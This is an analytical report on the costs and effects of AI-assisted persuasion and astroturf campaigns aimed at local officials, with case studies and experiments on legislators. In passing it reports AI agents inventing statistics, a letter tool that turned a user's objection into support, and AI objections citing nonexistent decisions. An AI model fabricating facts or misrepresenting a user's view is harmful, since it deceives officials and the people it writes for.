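To gain 51 votes, the campaign would need 1,020 conversations if each had an effect of 5 points, or 243 at 21 points, which means a reach of 51% or 12%. All the rates measured so far are much lower. The unpaid Meta advert led to conversations with 0.4% of the accounts it reached, and the paid one with 1.2%. Vector Political gave Javaid a range of response rates, and even the highest, 10%, would produce only 200 conversations and, at the largest effect, 42 switches.

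Real targeting is also less accurate than this example assumes. A voter file shows who voted in the past, so some of the 2,000 people on the list will stay home and some who vote won't be on it. Texting all 20,000 registered voters would avoid missing anyone, but it would cost $1,440 to gain the same 1.8 votes, or $800 each. Prolific would be useless because it has about 110,000 active users in the whole United States, or roughly eight in a district this size.

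The race would have to be extremely close for AI texting to decide it. Two voters switching sides would reverse a lead of three votes, and seven or eight would reverse a lead of about 15. About half of the contested school board races that Ballotpedia studied in 2024 ended within 10 points. If those margins were spread evenly across that range, fewer than 1% of contested races with 2,000 voters would be decided by three votes or fewer, and about 4% by 15 or fewer.

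An ordinary leaflet would probably win more votes. Mailing one to each of the 2,000 likely voters would cost $2,300, at $1.15 each. If the leaflet worked as well as the Oregon voting guides, about 35 people would switch, at a cost of $66 per switched voter. That is similar to the cost for the AI texts, but the mailing would win almost 20 times as many votes because far more people would see it. It would still fall short of the 51 needed, and 35 may be too high an estimate because the Oregon guides covered ballot measures, which are easier to influence than a choice between candidates.

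### The claim that council races come within reach of many groups

Some cost estimates for local influence are much lower because they include only the cost of running the LLM. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) argue in *Tailored Truths* that small political groups and businesses can now afford to influence council elections and district attorney races. They point out that 96% of American towns have fewer than 50,000 people and estimate that an LLM could debate everyone in a town of that size for about $50.

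The $50 is based on a tenth of a cent per debate with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model. The most persuasive version cost 0.45 cents per debate, or about $225 for the town. In that version, one AI agent suggested how to appeal to the person, a second supplied statistics, inventing them if necessary, and a third wrote the reply.

The persuasion result is weak. Thirty-three paid participants each read two written arguments and had four debates with the AI. After debating the three-agent version, 51% moved towards the AI's position, compared with 32% after reading a human-written argument. Each figure has a margin of about 17 points either way, so the difference could be due to chance. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

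Their cost estimate assumes that everyone in the town can be reached online and will take part. At the Wisconsin rates, texting 50,000 people would cost $3,600 and start 900 conversations, and the LLM would add $1 to $4. At the 15% turnout that Timm and colleagues assume for council elections, about 135 of the 900 would vote, and a 5-point effect would change about seven votes. A campaign that could identify the 7,500 likely voters could text only them and change about seven votes for $540.

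Many groups, such as neighbourhood associations and small developers, could afford to spend $540. But they could already afford a few hundred leaflets, and seven votes decide very few elections.

They also suggest that getting likely supporters to vote would be easier than changing minds. They did not test this, but it would avoid the biggest limit in the school board example, since nonvoters outnumber voters nine to one. Suppose half of the 18,000 nonvoters prefer the trailing candidate, and the campaign somehow knows which ones. VoteAmerica's *2016 "cold" SMS voter registration test results* cites a 2012 study in which get-out-the-vote mail raised turnout by 0.5 to 0.9 points, at $37 to $73 per net vote. At those rates, mailing all 9,000 would add 45 to 81 votes for about $3,000 to $3,300 in 2012 prices. The candidate needs 101, because each new voter changes the margin by one vote, while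 a voter who switches sides changes it by two.

This is an optimistic estimate. The review that Rogers and Middleton cite puts the cost of get-out-the-vote mail at $400 to $500 per extra voter, and few campaigns know the preferences of people who never vote in school board elections. An AI texting service would again get few replies. Texting the 9,000 supporters would cost $648 and start 162 conversations. If 5% of the people in those conversations voted as a result, the candidate would gain about eight votes.

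### Which costs AI lowers in a small race

AI mainly lowers *F*, the fixed cost in the formula. A small campaign that once needed a consultant to write its material, analyse past elections and prepare answers for voters can now do much of this with a software subscription. If *F* falls from $5,000 to $200 in the school board race, the fixed cost per persuaded voter drops from $2,778 to $111. Making the chatbot more persuasive saves much less, since raising its effect from 5 to 21 points cuts the texting cost by only $61 per persuaded voter.

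The saving is larger when AI supports a method that reaches more people. If the 2,000 leaflets also needed $1,000 of professional writing and design, the total cost would be $94 per persuaded voter. An LLM that did this work for free would cut that to $66.

AI lowers *c* very little, because postage and texting charges stay the same. A conversation now costs a few cents instead of $6 to $8 in a canvasser's wages, but only once a voter has agreed to talk.

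The number of voters persuaded, *N·r·e*, limits a small campaign. The size of the electorate fixes *N*, and AI has done little so far to raise *r*. Spending more on texts helps only if people who ignored the first message answer a later one. Ten rounds of texts would cost $1,440, and even if every round started 36 new conversations, only 18 people would switch.

Knocking on doors may raise *r* more than any software can. At a 5-point effect, one canvasser could hold the 1,020 conversations needed in about 23 working days, for roughly $7,000 in wages, or nothing if volunteers did the work. The canvasser would have to get more than half of the electorate to talk, which is difficult, but a well-known local candidate has a better chance of it than a text from an unknown number.

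## Documented astroturf campaigns aimed at local and regional bodies

A school board candidate who texts every likely voter soon runs out of people to persuade. A campaign aimed at the board itself only needs to put residents' names on messages, whether or not it persuades those residents. A few dozen messages may be enough where officials usually hear from nobody.

Asking supporters to write to officials is ordinary politics. A campaign becomes astroturf when a sponsor organises and pays for it but presents it as spontaneous public support. Some campaigns also file comments under real people's names without their consent. The simplest measure of cost is the price per message, which is total spending divided by the number of messages officials receive. Sponsors seldom disclose their spending, so this price is known for only a few campaigns.

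### What sponsors paid before LLMs

In 2017 the electricity company Entergy New Orleans wanted the city council to approve a gas-fired power plant costing about $210 million. Dozens of supporters in matching orange shirts came to a public hearing. The Lens, a local news site, revealed in 2018 that some were actors paid $60 to attend and $200 to speak. Entergy had hired a public relations firm, which brought in a company called Crowds on Demand. At those rates, 50 people in the audience and 10 speakers would cost $5,000, plus the two firms' fees.

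The council had already approved the plant 6 to 1 when the story came out. It later fined Entergy $5 million, about 2% of the plant's cost, and let the approval stand.

The lowest known price per message comes from a federal case. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stop internet providers from favouring some websites over others. The New York attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had spent $4.2 million, or roughly 47 cents a message, on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments and about half a million letters to Congress.

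The campaign paid lead generators to ask people to join. These are marketing firms that collect people's details in return for offers such as gift cards. Several of the firms fabricated people's consent instead of asking for it. Three of them paid $4.4 million in penalties, slightly more than the whole campaign had cost.

Before LLMs, one college student on the other side of the issue used simple software to file 7.7 million comments under made-up names at almost no cost. An LLM can also word every comment differently, which removes the repeated text that usually exposes a bulk campaign.

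### The emails to Southern California's air district

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric heat pumps. Heat pumps would have had to make up 30% of manufacturers' sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and each gas appliance sold would have carried a fee of $50 to $500. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

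Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, organised part of the opposition. The firm's clients include the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company, a leading opponent of the rules. Klink hired CiviClick, an AI advocacy platform based in Washington, D.C., that recruits people to write to officials and offers them AI-drafted messages.

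Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described the work in a sponsored Campaigns and Elections interview, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick contacted more than 500,000 people in the region from its own database of advocates through several channels, which produced more than 20,000 messages to the district. Halfway through, the district amended the rules, and its staff objected that people were commenting on the old version. CiviClick ran the campaign again and got three times as many emails as in the first round. If the two rounds account for all the messages, the first produced about 5,000 and the second about 15,000.

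The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. Clevinger said his side had won by one vote, but two members would have had to switch for the rules to pass, since one switch would have produced a 6–6 tie.

Klink did not tell the Los Angeles Times who paid for the campaign or how much it cost. At 7 cents a text, the unconfirmed price from the Wisconsin court race, texting 500,000 people once would cost $35,000, or $1.75 for each of the 20,000 emails. Texting each person three times would raise that to $5.25 per email. Email is cheaper than texting, but CiviClick's fee would be extra.

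The 20,000 messages equal 4% of the number of people contacted, over four times the reply rate in Wisconsin. The share of people who responded may be lower, because some could have written in both rounds. CiviClick also started with a list of people who had presumably supported earlier campaigns, which a residents' group or small developer would not have.

### Consent, AI and the vote

Public records and district staff confirm that the emails came through CiviClick, according to a Los Angeles Times story that GovTech republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The records and staff statements do not establish whether the people named had agreed, whether AI wrote the text, or whether the emails changed the result.

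The district's cybersecurity team contacted 172 of the people named as senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about it. At least three comments were therefore probably falsely attributed, though those people may have clicked a button on a form and forgotten. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the other 20,000 comments were falsely attributed.

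Staff also found several messages that came from one CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. A service that sends emails with people's consent might work the same way, so this alone doesn't prove forgery. Another email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Klink said the campaign had made it easy for residents to voice their own concerns.

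The evidence that AI wrote the emails is weaker. CiviClick advertises AI help with writing messages, and Clevinger said in the sponsored interview that the campaign used personalised messages instead of form letters. After the Los Angeles Times story, he told the newspaper and Takemura that CiviClick had not used AI in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, said he was highly skeptical of the denial.

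The district analysed the emails' language patterns and metadata but did not conclude that AI had written them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The case still helped prompt SB 1159, a California bill on AI-generated comments. GovTech's headline presents the use of AI as fact, although its reporters wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used it.

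The dispute matters less for the cost. People writing 15 emails an hour at $20 an hour could write 20,000 different emails for about $27,000. At the prices Musser used, an LLM could draft them for $12 to $480. A form letter with each person's name inserted would cost almost nothing, so AI would have saved a large sum only if the campaign wanted thousands of different emails.

The emails' effect on the vote is the hardest to establish. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, and that the district usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. Klink also said the emails had made the difference, but he and CiviClick were advertising their services. Neither news account quotes a board member who changed sides because of the emails.

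The board faced plenty of other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor for the Los Angeles area, had warned the board that his office would challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about cost. In such a close vote, any of these pressures could have swayed two members, as could the emails.

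### Bay Area air rules

The San Francisco Bay Area's air district also received similar emails, and their sponsor is better documented. The Bay Area Council, a business group, organised a campaign called the Common Sense Coalition, which used Speak4, a platform that also advertises AI features. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten emails carried the names of people who had not consented, according to a Sierra Club press release that CleanTechnica republished as *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Anthony Clewis, who lives in San Pablo, said the email in his name was forged.

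The district was deciding when to enforce a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. It received emails asking it to study the cost to households first, and in spring 2026 its staff recommended a one-year delay. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 of the emails came from a software company that uses AI, which the Council had paid.

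The 85 emails are less than 0.5% of the number sent in Southern California. If they influenced the staff, a campaign needs far fewer messages than CiviClick produced. But staff might have recommended the delay without the emails, because the Council is a large business group with its own access to officials and also openly pushed for more economic studies.

The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 between April and June 2026, and neither has explained what the money was for. The donation isn't a reliable measure of what the 85 emails cost, because the Council may have spent the money on something else, and Takemura dates the emails with disputed names to 2025, before the donation.

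Sponsors have yet to face penalties in either California case. Twenty-two state and local officials wrote to California's attorney general asking for an investigation of both campaigns. They also sent the letter to the district attorneys of Los Angeles, San Francisco, Alameda and Santa Clara counties, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Takemura found no formal investigation under way when she reported on the Southern California case.

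### Pipeline emails in North Carolina

In 2025 the commissioners of Forsyth County, North Carolina, received hundreds of emails that seemed to come from residents who supported a planned natural gas pipeline. Carolina Political Review's *A Fossil Fuel Company Attempted to Fake a Grassroots Movement. It backfired* (2025) reports that the emails were part of a campaign on behalf of the project's owners and that they hurt the campaign's cause.

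CiviClick was involved in mass emails supporting the pipeline in the state. Two county commissioners replied to emails that appeared to come from constituents, who told them they had not sent any. E&E News, which covers energy, reported this in 2025, according to Takemura. As in Southern California, there is evidence that some of the named senders had not consented, but these accounts contain no evidence that AI wrote the emails.

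The two commissioners discovered the problem by replying. A county commissioner who gets a few hundred emails can check some of them the same way, while the Southern California district wrote to 172 people and five answered. People may be more willing to answer a local politician than a regulator's cybersecurity team.

### Flock cameras in Knox County and Cleveland

Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and record where each car was seen. In July 2026, as residents of Knox County, Tennessee, were turning against the sheriff's Flock cameras, some received texts from local area codes sent by a group called Neighbors for Strong Communities. The group was incorporated in Washington, D.C., only the month before, and its directors included several political consultants, according to Direct Message News' *Knox County cancelled a Flock Safety contract* (2026), which summarises an investigation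 by The Intercept.

The texts linked to an online form. Ashley Smith, who had been active in local conservative politics for years, filled it in twice. She got nothing back when she opposed the cameras, but when she pretended to support them, she got a draft email to her commissioners that gave no sign that AI had written it. Smith looked up the group's incorporation papers and posted what she found. At least nine other residents said they had received the same texts.

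*Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, calls the campaign the product of a "partnership" between Flock and the nonprofit. The nonprofit said on its website that Flock had contributed its experience with the technology and that the nonprofit had designed and run the campaign independently. Neither answered The Intercept's questions, and who paid for the texts is unknown. The texts contained a link with the word "influent" in it, and at least two of the nonprofit's directors helped found Influent, a company that uses AI to write letters to officials.

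Most of the emails seem to have come from real people. Larsen Jay, then a county commissioner, gave The Intercept eight of them. All eight were different and several had personal details, but they were similar enough that he took them for form letters. Two residents confirmed sending theirs, though one had since changed her mind. The evidence here is almost the reverse of that from Southern California, because AI clearly helped write the emails but nobody has shown that any were sent without consent.

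Consent can still fail when AI rewrites what a person has typed. In *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?*, Antell (2026) describes using the same group's tool to comment on the planned merger of Paramount Skydance and Warner Bros. Discovery. She typed an objection, and the tool returned a letter in favour. The group's spokesman admitted this should not have happened and said the group had strengthened its safeguards. Antell noticed because she opposes the merger and was testing the tool, but someone who clicked through quickly might have sent the opposite of their opinion under their own name.

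The campaign failed to keep the cameras in place. On 27 July the commissioners rejected an immediate ban and decided to keep discussing the cameras, according to WIVK's *Knox County Commission Votes to Continue Flock Camera Debate, Rejects Immediate Ban* (2026). According to Sieber's *Knox County joins cities nationwide in removing Flock cameras* (2026), they voted unanimously on 31 August to have the cameras removed within 30 days. About 100 people attended, many holding signs against the cameras. Other accounts say the county cancelled a contract, but Sieber reports that commissioners could not confirm whether the sheriff had an active one. Flock had already received more than $2 million.

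The texts may have helped to delay the ban in July, though there is no evidence that they did. Jay said that in face-to-face conversations people opposed the cameras by 99 to 1, and the emails could not hide that. Opponents had organised letters too. Americans for Prosperity, a national conservative group, ran a page called *Tell Knox County Commissioners* that let people send a prepared letter against the cameras with a click. The page carried the group's name, so officials could find out who was behind it.

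Texts supporting Flock arrived before Cleveland's contract with the company was due to expire, according to Signal Cleveland's *Mysterious Cleveland texts promote Flock traffic license plate readers*. They came from "Sam with NDC", and one linked to a page with the logo of the National Diversity Coalition, a Los Angeles nonprofit. The coalition said it had no such employee and would take legal action against whoever was using its name.

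People who clicked "support" got an AI-written email to send to their council member. When councilman Kris Harsh typed "Crime hurts us all", the tool added several sentences about cameras catching criminals and recovering stolen property. Harsh said he and his colleagues had received about 20 such emails, and he warned his colleagues about astroturfing. Clues on the web pages pointed to a California lobbyist, who did not respond to Signal Cleveland. Flock would not say whether it was involved.

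### AI objections to British planning applications

Residents can also buy this kind of help. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on Objector, a British service that charges £45 to check a planning application for grounds to object and write an objection letter. It can also write a speech for the planning committee. A couple in Kent built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing a project near their home. Another service, Planningobjection.com, was selling AI-written letters for £99.

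A real resident pays for and signs each of these letters, so they aren't astroturf. Each one costs £45, which is far more than a bulk comment but less than the several hundred pounds a planning lawyer or consultant would usually charge. Planning Magazine describes a British service that can send a person's objection to every project under review, which would bring the price per message down to pennies. A free chatbot can also write an objection, so the £45 mostly pays for the work of setting up the prompts and gathering the planning rules.

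English planning officers judge objections on their planning arguments, so one letter that cites the right policy can count for more than a hundred that only express dislike. An LLM gives residents that knowledge cheaply, but it can also invent cases. A planning lawyer told The Guardian that he had seen AI-written objections citing nonexistent decisions. Officers have to check these citations, so a letter that costs the sender a few pounds can take up an hour of a council's time.

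### Campaigns that used local institutions

When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built a data centre in Memphis, the city's chamber of commerce promoted it heavily. The campaign used neither AI platforms nor bulk emails, but it included the chamber's first mailer in recent memory, which gave incorrect information about government oversight of the site, according to ProPublica. The mailer was not astroturf in the strict sense, since it came from the chamber itself. Officials also had no vote for the campaign to influence, because xAI had not sought tax incentives that would have needed their approval.

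The oil and gas industry paid for a campaign against a solar project in Knox County, Ohio, according to CJR's *Fossil fuel interests are working to kill solar in one Ohio county*. A former gas executive worked on the campaign behind the scenes. The county's long-standing newspaper joined it after a company that publishes partisan content under the names of local papers bought the newspaper.

Both campaigns relied on institutions that residents already knew. A month-old nonprofit can't buy that familiarity from an AI company, and in Tennessee the nonprofit's unfamiliar name made Smith suspicious.

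### Which part of the price AI lowers

Unlike forged comments, genuine emails have to come from willing residents, and most of the money goes to finding them. The table compares known prices with estimates that assume each person is sent one 7-cent text.

| What the sponsor gets | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comment to a federal agency, often without consent, 2017 | $0.47 | Totals from the New York attorney general |
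| Email from a resident, if 4% of those texted send one | $1.75 | Estimate, using CiviClick's ratio |
| Email from a resident, if 1% do | $7 | Estimate |
| Email from a resident, if 0.1% do | $70 | Estimate |
| Actor in the audience, New Orleans | $60 | Reported fee |
| Actor who speaks, New Orleans | $200 | Reported fee |

In a district with 10,000 registered voters, a developer could send 7,500 texts at 7 cents each, or $525 in total, and start about 75 conversations, the same number as a candidate could. If one in three led to an email, the planning commission would get 25 emails, at a cost to the developer of $21 each. That may be more emails than a planning commission usually gets on a case. The same conversations would win a candidate only about four votes, at $140 each, assuming a 5-point effect.

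AI affects this sum in two ways. It can write 25 different emails, which saves little because a volunteer could do that in about two hours. It can also talk to the people who reply and encourage them to act. In the British petition experiments, these conversations raised signing by 13 to 20 percentage points. A 17-point gain here would raise the share who send an email from a third to a half, producing about 37 emails at $14 each. The gain might be smaller among residents who aren't paid to talk.

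Forging names would save a sponsor more than AI does, because filing comments without asking anyone avoids the texting, which is nearly the whole cost. The penalties in the net neutrality case show that forgery can cost more than it saves, but they followed a state attorney general's investigation into millions of comments. A town clerk who suspects that 25 emails are forged is unlikely to get the same help.

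### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Researchers can study only campaigns that somebody exposed, and exposure usually depended on luck or carelessness. Actors in New Orleans talked to a reporter. Klink took credit for the Southern California campaign in a trade publication, and the Los Angeles Times then obtained the records. The North Carolina commissioners happened to reply to the emails, and Smith in Tennessee searched for incorporation papers.

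A campaign with a few dozen willing senders, varied wording and an established local group as its public face would have avoided all of these. The number of exposed campaigns is therefore a minimum for the total. Exposed campaigns are also probably larger and cruder than the typical one. They probably involve forged names more often, because people complain when their names are misused but have no reason to when they agreed to send an AI-written email.

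The documented cases are also skewed by subject. All the American campaigns that used AI platforms concerned energy, air pollution or surveillance cameras, where national groups such as the Sierra Club follow local decisions and have the staff to question suspicious emails. None concerned a school board or a new housing development. Sponsors may not have run campaigns there, or nobody may have looked for them.

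Bloomberg's reporting suggests that the practice is broader, at least for energy. In June 2026, it found that energy projects and green regulations had drawn large numbers of comments, often written with automation tools and AI, according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). The comments include some from openly organised campaigns and from people who used a chatbot to help them write, so the reporting doesn't show how many were astroturf.

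The known cases can't establish how often such campaigns succeed either. In New Orleans and Southern California, the sponsors' side won before anyone exposed the campaign. In Tennessee and North Carolina, officials learned about the emails while they were still deliberating, and the emails didn't help the sponsors. Early exposure may explain the different outcomes, but the Flock cameras were also deeply unpopular, and officials would probably have rejected them anyway.

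## What moves local officials: experiments, hearing records and the value of a letter

Randomised experiments can show whether emails change votes, which can't be told from exposed campaigns because the officials faced many other pressures at the same time. Political scientists have run several such experiments on American state legislators, but there seem to be none on school boards, city councils or planning commissions. Conclusions about local bodies therefore depend on how much a part-time council member resembles a state legislator.

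### Experiments on state legislators

Legislators seem to respond when they learn what their constituents want. In 2008 the political scientists Butler and Nickerson polled 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending plans for a special session of the legislature. They gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted.

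The most relevant experiment for letter campaigns took place in Michigan in 2011, during a campaign for a bill to make schools adopt anti-bullying policies. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes the experiment, which Bergan ran with Rick Cole. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill and asked if they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned legislators a target of 0, 22, 33 or 65 calls.

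Legislators assigned to receive any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and 65 calls had no more effect than 22. Bergan's explanation is that state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most issues, so even a few calls may be enough. Local boards usually hear from fewer people still, so a few letters might matter as much there.

But the Michigan legislature has only 148 members, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The bill also got little press coverage, and the parties had no clear positions on it. Bergan expects smaller effects on more publicised and polarising issues. An earlier experiment of his with emails from volunteers also found a significant rise in support, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an online review of this research. The review concludes that message campaigns work but that none of the evidence is strong.

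Lobbyists have had less success. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments in which three lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators in two state legislatures factual information about pending bills or budget items. In the first, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed members in person on veterans' bills, and a legislative staffer gave other members the same information. In the other three, lobbyists for colleges emailed research or forecasts and asked legislators to tweet their support.

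| Who gave the information | Measure of support | Change, percentage points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| Legislative staffer, in person | Co-sponsoring a bill | 4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Tweets | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Tweets | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| College association, 2018 | Tweets | 0 | None, because nobody tweeted |

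Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. The staffer's effect is similar to the 5 points that the same staffer achieved in an experiment the year before, but the later result on its own could be due to chance. The email experiments are weak evidence because at most 3.4% of legislators in any group tweeted their support.

Camp and colleagues also describe a 2020 experiment by Yan that compared phone calls to state legislators from an interest group's staff and from constituents. The staff's calls did not raise support for the group's bill, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. If that is right, a developer gains more from getting 20 residents to write than from writing 20 letters itself, which is why sponsors pay for astroturf.

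But officials don't always want to know what the public thinks. In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 legislators to look at an online dashboard of their own constituents' opinions. Only 11% looked in the first of two experiments and 2.3% in the second, and those who looked were no better at judging what their constituents thought. The dashboard used data from a 2016 survey and legislators had to seek it out, whereas the researchers in New Mexico delivered a few timely results about a vote that was weeks away at most. A letter about next Tuesday's zoning case is more like the New Mexico results, because it arrives unasked and concerns a decision the official is about to make.

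### AI-written letters to legislators

The constituents in these experiments were real, but Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators would respond as readily to letters that no constituent had written. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes the test. In 2020 they asked students to write left-leaning and right-leaning letters on six issues, then trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, on those letters to write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared the reply rates.

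| Issue | Reply rate for AI letters, compared with student letters |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health care | Almost identical |
| Education | Higher, but possibly by chance |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | About 4 points lower |
| All six issues | About 2 points lower |

Some of the AI-written letters contained telltale mistakes. One introduced its writer as "Rebecca Johnson," a single father, and the confused office wrote back to ask for a meeting in person, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Current LLMs rarely make such mistakes, so the gap between AI-written and human-written letters would probably be smaller today.

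The test measured replies, and an office can reply politely to a letter and still ignore it when the vote comes. It therefore shows that AI letters could get past the person who opens the mail, but not that they could change a vote. Nobody seems to have repeated it on officials with a newer model. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) describes a planned survey experiment on how the public's attitudes to contacting officials change once people know that AI may have drafted the letters.

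The nearest recent evidence on AI-written appeals comes from an online petition site that added an AI writing tool. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), raters scored 417 petitions from before and after the change. The average score rose from 2.73 to 3.43 for writing quality and from 2.46 to 3.12 for persuasiveness, but the petitions were no more successful. Better writing may help little when everyone's writing improves, or poor writing may never have been why petitions failed.

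### Who speaks at local hearings

Local officials hear from very few residents in person. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings held in 115 California cities from 2015 to 2024, and matched the speakers to voter and property records. About one registered voter in 1,000 speaks at a council meeting in a given year, and most of those who do come more than once. The median meeting has 12 speakers from the public. Speakers differ from other registered voters in several ways:

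| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

The gaps seem larger at planning meetings. Einstein, Palmer and Glick studied planning and zoning boards in 97 towns around Boston and found that speakers were eight years older on average than other voters.

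At the California rate, about ten people a year would speak to the council in a city with 10,000 registered voters, fewer than the 25 emails a developer could get for $525. Smaller cities have higher rates, though, and the smallest city in the California data has about 31,000 residents, so more people may speak in a small town than this estimate suggests.

Making it easier to take part does not necessarily bring in different people. Most of the cities let residents speak by phone or video during the pandemic, and many later stopped. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change what kinds of people spoke. AI help with letters might likewise produce more letters from the kinds of people who already write. The comparison is loose, though, because a resident with poor English has more to gain from an LLM than from a video link.

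### Whether comments predict planning votes

Nie et al. (2025) note in *Evaluating Citizen Participation in Local Public Meetings* that much of the research on public meetings measures who takes part but not whether taking part has any influence. Alexander Sahn's study of the San Francisco Planning Commission is an exception. It covers about 42,500 comments, according to *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024), a summary by California YIMBY, which campaigns for more housing. The commission was more likely to approve projects that drew more favourable comments. People who lived near a project were more likely to comment, and especially to oppose it.

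California YIMBY's *Stacking the Deck* (2022), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that decisions matched the preferences of neighbourhood and business groups more closely than those of housing groups, and the preferences of white commenters more closely than those of all other racial groups combined.

Sahn's study does not show that the comments caused the decisions. A good project may attract both supportive comments and votes, and a developer who has already made concessions to the neighbours will face fewer objections and a commission more willing to approve the project. To isolate the effect of the comments, researchers would need to vary them at random, as Bergan and Cole varied the calls.

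In *Public Commenting and Accountability*, Sahn and Simko suggest why officials might listen to commenters, who are an unrepresentative group. Commenters tend to be well informed and engaged, so they may be among the few voters able to hold officials to account at the next election. That would give a letter weight in a town where four votes can decide a school board seat. An official who thinks this way would care whether the sender votes locally, and would have no reason to fear a letter that didn't come from a voter.

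Most council votes are not close enough for comments to decide them. Martin and Venugopal found that 87% of votes were unanimous and only about 1% failed. About 5% were close, meaning that one member switching would have tied or reversed the result. Their figures imply that land-use votes were somewhat more contentious, with 81% unanimous and about 7% close.

Comments may still have an effect before the vote. Applicants can withdraw a project that has angered the neighbours, or shrink it and win unanimous approval for the smaller version. Voting records don't show that influence, so a small share of close votes doesn't prove that residents have little power.

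### Why a letter carries information, and how AI weakens it

Officials can learn from a letter even if its arguments are poor, because the writer took the trouble to send it. Economists call this a signal. The argument that AI weakens the signal goes as follows:

1. An official wants to know how strongly residents feel about a proposal but can't observe it directly.
2. Writing a letter takes time, so people write only if they care enough to give up that time.
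3. The official can therefore infer that each writer cares at least that much, and that many letters mean many such people.
4. If an LLM reduces the work to a minute, people who care only slightly will write too.
5. If a sponsor can produce letters without residents' involvement, the number of letters depends on the sponsor's budget.
6. The official can no longer tell which letters come from people who care, and gives all of them less weight.
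7. A resident who spent an evening on her letter loses influence, although she did nothing differently.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate steps 3 to 6. Suppose two towns have 1,000 residents each. In the first, 20 people care strongly about a rezoning, and in the second nobody does. Everyone else in both towns cares slightly. When a letter takes an hour to write, only the people who care strongly write, so the first council gets 20 letters and the second gets none. When a letter takes a minute, a tenth of the people who care slightly also write, so the first council gets 118 letters and the second gets 100. The towns' views on the rezoning differ as much as before, but the councils now get almost the same number of letters.

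Some officials say this has already happened. In *Arguing with the Machine*, the legislator McCabe writes that he could once respect the effort behind a constituent's rebuttal even when he disagreed with it, but that now anyone with a cheap AI subscription can answer everything a legislator publishes with 2,500 polished words. *What the data center votes mean for public engagement* (Sanchez, 2026) makes the same point about planning departments' inboxes.

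Form letters, email and one-click petitions made it easier to write to officials long before LLMs. Political scientist Michael Neblo told Congress that offices flooded with digital messages often struggle to identify genuine sentiment, according to Ohio State University. AI makes the problem worse, because officials can no longer spot a bulk campaign by its identical wording.

The Michigan result also fits the argument badly, because if 65 calls have no more effect than 22, legislators are not adding up messages as step 3 assumes. They may notice only that some constituents care about an issue they thought nobody was following. In that case, the greater danger is a small campaign that fakes local concern. A few dozen varied letters can do that, and they attract less suspicion than 20,000.

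AI also makes it easier to write to officials for people who care a great deal about an issue but find writing difficult or work two jobs. Their silence used to mislead officials as well. Whether officials end up better or worse informed depends on how many of the new letters come from such people and how many from sponsors, which nobody has counted.

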